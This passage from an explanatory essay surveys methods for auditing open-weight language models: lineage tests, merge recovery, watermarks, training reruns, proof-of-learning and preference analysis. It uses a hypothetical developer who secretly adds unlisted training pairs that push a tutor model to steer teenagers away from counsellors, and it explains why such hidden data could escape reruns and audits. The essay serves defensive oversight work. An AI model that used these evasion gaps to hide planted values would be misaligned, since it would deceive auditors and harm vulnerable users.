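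Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found a stronger signal. Models memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. The tester measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text in a sample of Lab A's training data, then correlates those probabilities with the order of the texts in training. If Lab A shuffled its data, an unrelated model's probabilities should not correlate with that order. For the original models, the correlation was tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, but with enough texts it can be clearly distinguished from chance.

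Across more than 40 tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was around one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. In three of those six, the tuning had badly damaged the model. The test also works when a service returns only text and no probabilities, so Lab A could in principle try it on D's app, though D's standing instructions would interfere. The test also exposed an error in a published record. The documentation for one Pythia model listed a version of the data without duplicates as its training data, but the test results matched the order of the ordinary version.

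But the tester needs A's training order. Developers who fear copyright claims may not want to publish it, so Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Lab A already has the full order, so it can run the test itself.

This test also helps establish which of two models came first. The weight comparisons by Zhu and colleagues and by Thakur and Khoury can show only that the models are related, so B could claim that A had copied from B. A model that carries traces of the order in A's training run must come from that run. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) traces descent through later generations. Tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and later generations inherit the increase, so a model that assigns unusually high probability to B's examples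 probably descends from B's model. Given the actual training examples, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time in 25 small family trees, where guessing would usually have been right 17% of the time.

B's pairs could therefore help show that C's model descends from B's, which is another reason to keep them. But Ogawa and colleagues used ordinary supervised fine-tuning. DPO often makes both answers in a pair less probable, so the signal may be weaker or even reversed for a preference-tuned model.

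### Merged and distilled models

C's merge doesn't fit a family tree with one parent per model, and Ogawa and colleagues leave merges out. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, show that for many merges the recipe is recoverable from the weights. Take one weight that is 0.100 in Lab A's model, 0.104 in B's, 0.098 in the other parent and 0.101 in C's merge. Measured from A's value, the changes are 0.004, −0.002 and 0.001, so C's proportions have to satisfy:

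0.001 = w₁ × 0.004 + w₂ × (−0.002)

Equal shares of 0.5 fit, but so do many other values. With about half a million sampled weights, only one pair fits well. Unless A's weights are subtracted first, the parents are so alike that the calculation returns noise.

One public merge combined three models in proportions its author gave as 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the case ambiguous, because two of the parents differed from the base in nearly the same way. The tool also needs a list of candidate parents, and if the true parent is missing from it, the fitted proportions describe distant ancestors instead. It is therefore better at confirming C's record than at reconstructing a missing one.

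Distillation is the larger gap, because a fresh model trained on the answers of Lab A's inherits none of its weights.

| Test | What the tester needs | Merged model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights of both models | Can locate shared layers | Counts as unrelated |
| Thakur and Khoury | Weights, with matching architectures | Partial relationship | Counts as unrelated |
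| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of the weights | Recovers proportions from a good list of candidates | Invisible |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers, and suitable control models | Names one parent at most | Could pass for a tuned version |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Answers, and the parent's training order | Detects averages of tuned versions | Uncertain |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Token probabilities, and examples of the tuning data | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

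A developer can prepare for this by planting a secret pattern before release. *PROSE*, the method in *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), survived distillation on 1,000 examples, only 5% of which touched the pattern's subject area, while five older methods failed. The pattern in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) uses an error-correcting code and remained readable under four merging methods when the marked model contributed 40%. Neither method helps with models already on the hub, and a planted pattern identifies an owner but reveals nothing about the owner's preference data.

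### The stated data and no other

*Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) raises the question of whether an education board would adopt an AI tutor if it couldn't be sure what the model was trained on. According to the paper, developers' model cards make "general and unverifiable claims" about training data, especially for the later stages of training.

An auditor can check the record by repeating the training. Starting from Lab A's published weights, the auditor trains on B's pairs in their original order, with B's settings, and compares the result with B's model. The two won't match exactly, because processors add long lists of numbers in an order that varies between runs, which changes the rounding. Comparing two such reruns with each other shows how large these differences normally are, and the auditor can treat a much larger difference from B's model as suspicious.

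Checking Lab B's record by repeating the training would cost about $22. The record describes training all 8 billion weights, which takes more memory than a single A100 has. Eight A100s running at 40% of their top speed would finish the 4×10¹⁸ operations in just over an hour. Lab A's pretraining took 180,000 times as many operations, so repeating it at the same rate would cost about $4 million.

The better-known protocols are meant for training runs that are too expensive to repeat in full. In proof-of-learning, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and lists the data used between them. The verifier repeats selected stretches of training and rejects the proof if the result of any stretch is too far from the next saved copy. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds two safeguards.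 First, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. This makes it harder to search afterwards for a run that fits a false account of the training. Second, the verifier checks whether given examples were really used in a stretch by testing how well the model fits them, since a model briefly fits the examples it has just seen better than others. The paper's checks caught every attack then known against proof-of-learning.

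These checks work better for confirming data that B lists than for finding data it leaves out. The auditor must already have a particular pair to test whether it was in the training. Suppose B added 320 unlisted pairs that teach the model to steer teenagers away from counsellors. They would take up ten of 1,885 training steps. The auditor's rerun would produce a slightly different model, but the difference might be no larger than rounding could explain, and nothing in B's files would give the auditor a reason to ask about counsellors.

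B's record is at least easier to check than Lab A's, because anyone can download the weights B started from. If B hid a long training run before or after the documented one, the rerun would miss its target by a wide margin. An auditor of Lab A has to rely on A's own account of what happened before the first saved copy.

A rerun also can't reveal the verdicts that B deleted. They never entered the training, so the rerun will match whether or not B discloses them. To check for deletions, the auditor could have the same writer model produce 1,000 new prompts with answers, then have the same judge assess them under the stated instruction. In B's invented record, the judge sided with individual choice in about 3% of the original cases, so the auditor should see about 30 such verdicts. If B's 60,000 pairs contain none, B must have removed them or used another instruction. Judging the new pairs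 costs about $5 at the price assumed earlier. But the auditor would also need the request that B gave the writer model, which B's one-page record leaves out, and the judge's developer must not have retired the model.

The record also names the model that wrote the answers, which can now be checked against some independent evidence. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) tested 19 models trained on other models' output and picked out the true teacher from four candidates far more often than chance. This was harder when the teacher had been given unusual instructions, which the researchers addressed by showing each candidate a few examples in the student's style. B's training is different because the same model wrote both the chosen and the rejected answers, and DPO rewards only the contrast between them. The judge wrote nothing, so it probably leaves much less evidence.

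Secure hardware could make the check more exact. Some data-centre processors, including Nvidia's H100, can run a program in memory that the machine's owner can't read or alter, and can sign a statement about it with a key built into the chip. B's training program could record the fingerprints of the starting weights, the pairs and the finished weights. If the starting weights matched Lab A's release and the finished weights matched the file on the hub, 320 extra pairs could not have gone unrecorded, and the check would not need to allow for rounding.

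B would have to decide on this before training, though, and everyone else would have to trust the chip's manufacturer and inspect the training program. The statement would still cover only what went into the training. To prove which instruction produced the verdicts, B would also have to run the judge on the same kind of hardware, or persuade the judge's developer to sign the judge's answers.

### The stated norms

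An auditor with the pairs can investigate what they reward without relying on B's description. The oldest tool for this, described in *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), uses a program to turn a set of verdicts into a short list of readable principles. An AI annotator then applies the principles to test how well they account for the verdicts.

The same procedure can test B's stated instruction. Suppose a fresh judge following that instruction agrees with 97% of B's verdicts, while one told to choose the longer answer agrees with 55%. Family duty then explains the verdicts much better than length does. If the judge choosing by length also agreed with 90%, perhaps because the family-first answers were usually longer, the auditor would need pairs of answers of equal length to separate the two explanations.

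*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), by Movva and colleagues, presents a method for finding the preferences in a dataset without guessing the principles first. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down the difference between two answers into a limited number of features, such as joking or refusing. A language model describes the features, and a statistical model estimates how each one affects an answer's chance of being preferred. This separates what a dataset could measure, given how its answers differ, from what its judges preferred. In seven datasets, a few readable features explained most of what could be predicted about the verdicts. Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while the annotators of HH-RLHF and PRISM marked them down. Users of LMArena, a site where visitors vote on anonymous models' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of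 toxic answers.

A record wouldn't contain a finding like that last one, since nobody at LMArena instructed the voters to prefer toxicity. For B, the method should quickly identify "stresses obligations to parents" as the strongest feature. It might also reveal something B hadn't noticed, such as a penalty for mentioning outside help. *From Weights to Words* (2026) continues this line of work by putting a preference model's inferences into plain language and letting people edit them.

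None of these tools can recover the exact instruction. An exception for people in danger affects only pairs where someone is in danger, and hardly any of those remain after B's deletions. A readable summary would also miss a trait hidden in data that never mentions it, like the traits that passed between models through lists of numbers.

The auditor therefore also has to test the finished model, and should give Lab A's model the same test so that B isn't blamed for values its model inherited. If B's model advises deferring to parents in 80 of 100 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%. A sample of that size is enough to distinguish B's model from A's, at 20%, but not from a rival derivative at 75%.

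A record makes such an audit more useful because the auditor can use its list of topics to predict where B's model should differ from A's. If the model has changed on other topics as well, the tuning may have had wider effects than B expected, or B may have left something out of the record. The auditor can't tell which from the model's answers alone, but can use them to decide where to rerun the training or search the pairs.

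### Who could run the checks

A model hub could run this check itself, since it already has the files. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model and returns a result in about two minutes, without a GPU. At that rate, scanning the roughly 2.9 million model repositories that Hugging Face hosted in July 2026 would take one machine 11 years, or 100 machines about 40 days. Keeping up with new uploads would be easy. The hub could show the result next to the uploader's own `base_model` entry.

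In the tool's main test, it identified the right parent for all 13 derivatives and made no false matches in 107 comparisons between models from different families. That is encouraging, but zero errors in 107 comparisons is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 3%, which across millions of models would mean tens of thousands of false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed relative, and they phrase every result as "statistically consistent" with descent. A hub should do the same and let uploaders contest the result. The tool's reference collection covers only 37 original models, and Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim that it can stop someone determined to evade it.

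They also mention a 2025 dispute that shows why a neutral party would help. An anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in models from Huawei and Alibaba. Huawei denied copying, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no independent party could rerun it. The number meant little to outsiders who didn't know the range for unrelated models, which is about 0.3 to 0.7.

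A hub could also refuse to display a record without a valid signature. It can't check the data unless uploaders hand over their pairs, and most would probably leave the hub instead.

Lab A can run the strongest test of descent because it knows its own training order. It would have to be careful with the weaker tests, because if it sent warning letters to 1,000 developers based on next-token agreement alone, between 50 and 100 of them could be innocent. Even if A proved that B's model is a derivative, the common licences would give A no right to see B's pairs.

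Regulators and courts can demand documents, so they are well suited to checks that require secret data. An official could receive the pairs in confidence, repeat the run for $22 and publish only the conclusion. But B would be hard to reach, because under the EU and Chinese rules such demands go to providers, and B probably isn't one.

D cannot compel anyone, but it can choose another model. It could refuse to use B's or C's work unless it gets the record and, under a confidentiality agreement, access to the pairs. One rerun costs about $22, and 1,000 fresh verdicts cost about $5. A behavioural test with 400 questions in three wordings, asked five times each, gives 6,000 answers per model. Grading the answers from A's and B's models costs $30, at 500 tokens per answer and $5 per million tokens. The computing costs less than $60 in total, though somebody must also spend several days on the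 work. Smaller buyers could share the results, since many apps may use the same derivative.

### Judging behaviour alone

D may wonder whether the record is worth the trouble if it has to test the model anyway. A behavioural test checks the answers pupils will read, and it works even on models whose makers have vanished, lied or never kept notes. It also catches inherited and accidental values, which an honest record of B's intentions would miss. D can run the test on the actual product, with D's own instructions and the compressed version that pupils will use. Even a complete and truthful record of Perplexity's tuning would not have revealed that compression brought back the refusals.

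The decision to launch should depend more on how the app behaves than on any document. A flawless record would not justify launching the app if it sends a frightened girl back to the relatives who are forcing her to marry, and gaps in the record are no reason to keep it from pupils if it reliably directs her to help.

But a test covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask. D might write 400 questions about family life and none about forced marriage, unless the line in B's record about 2,100 deleted verdicts prompted it to add some.

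A model's behaviour also can't show who is responsible. Lineage tests can identify the models in the chain even without a record, so D can compare their answers, but showing what B intended still requires B's data and instruction. A court dividing the cost of an injury needs to know what B intended, although a buyer who simply wants a safe app can often manage without knowing.
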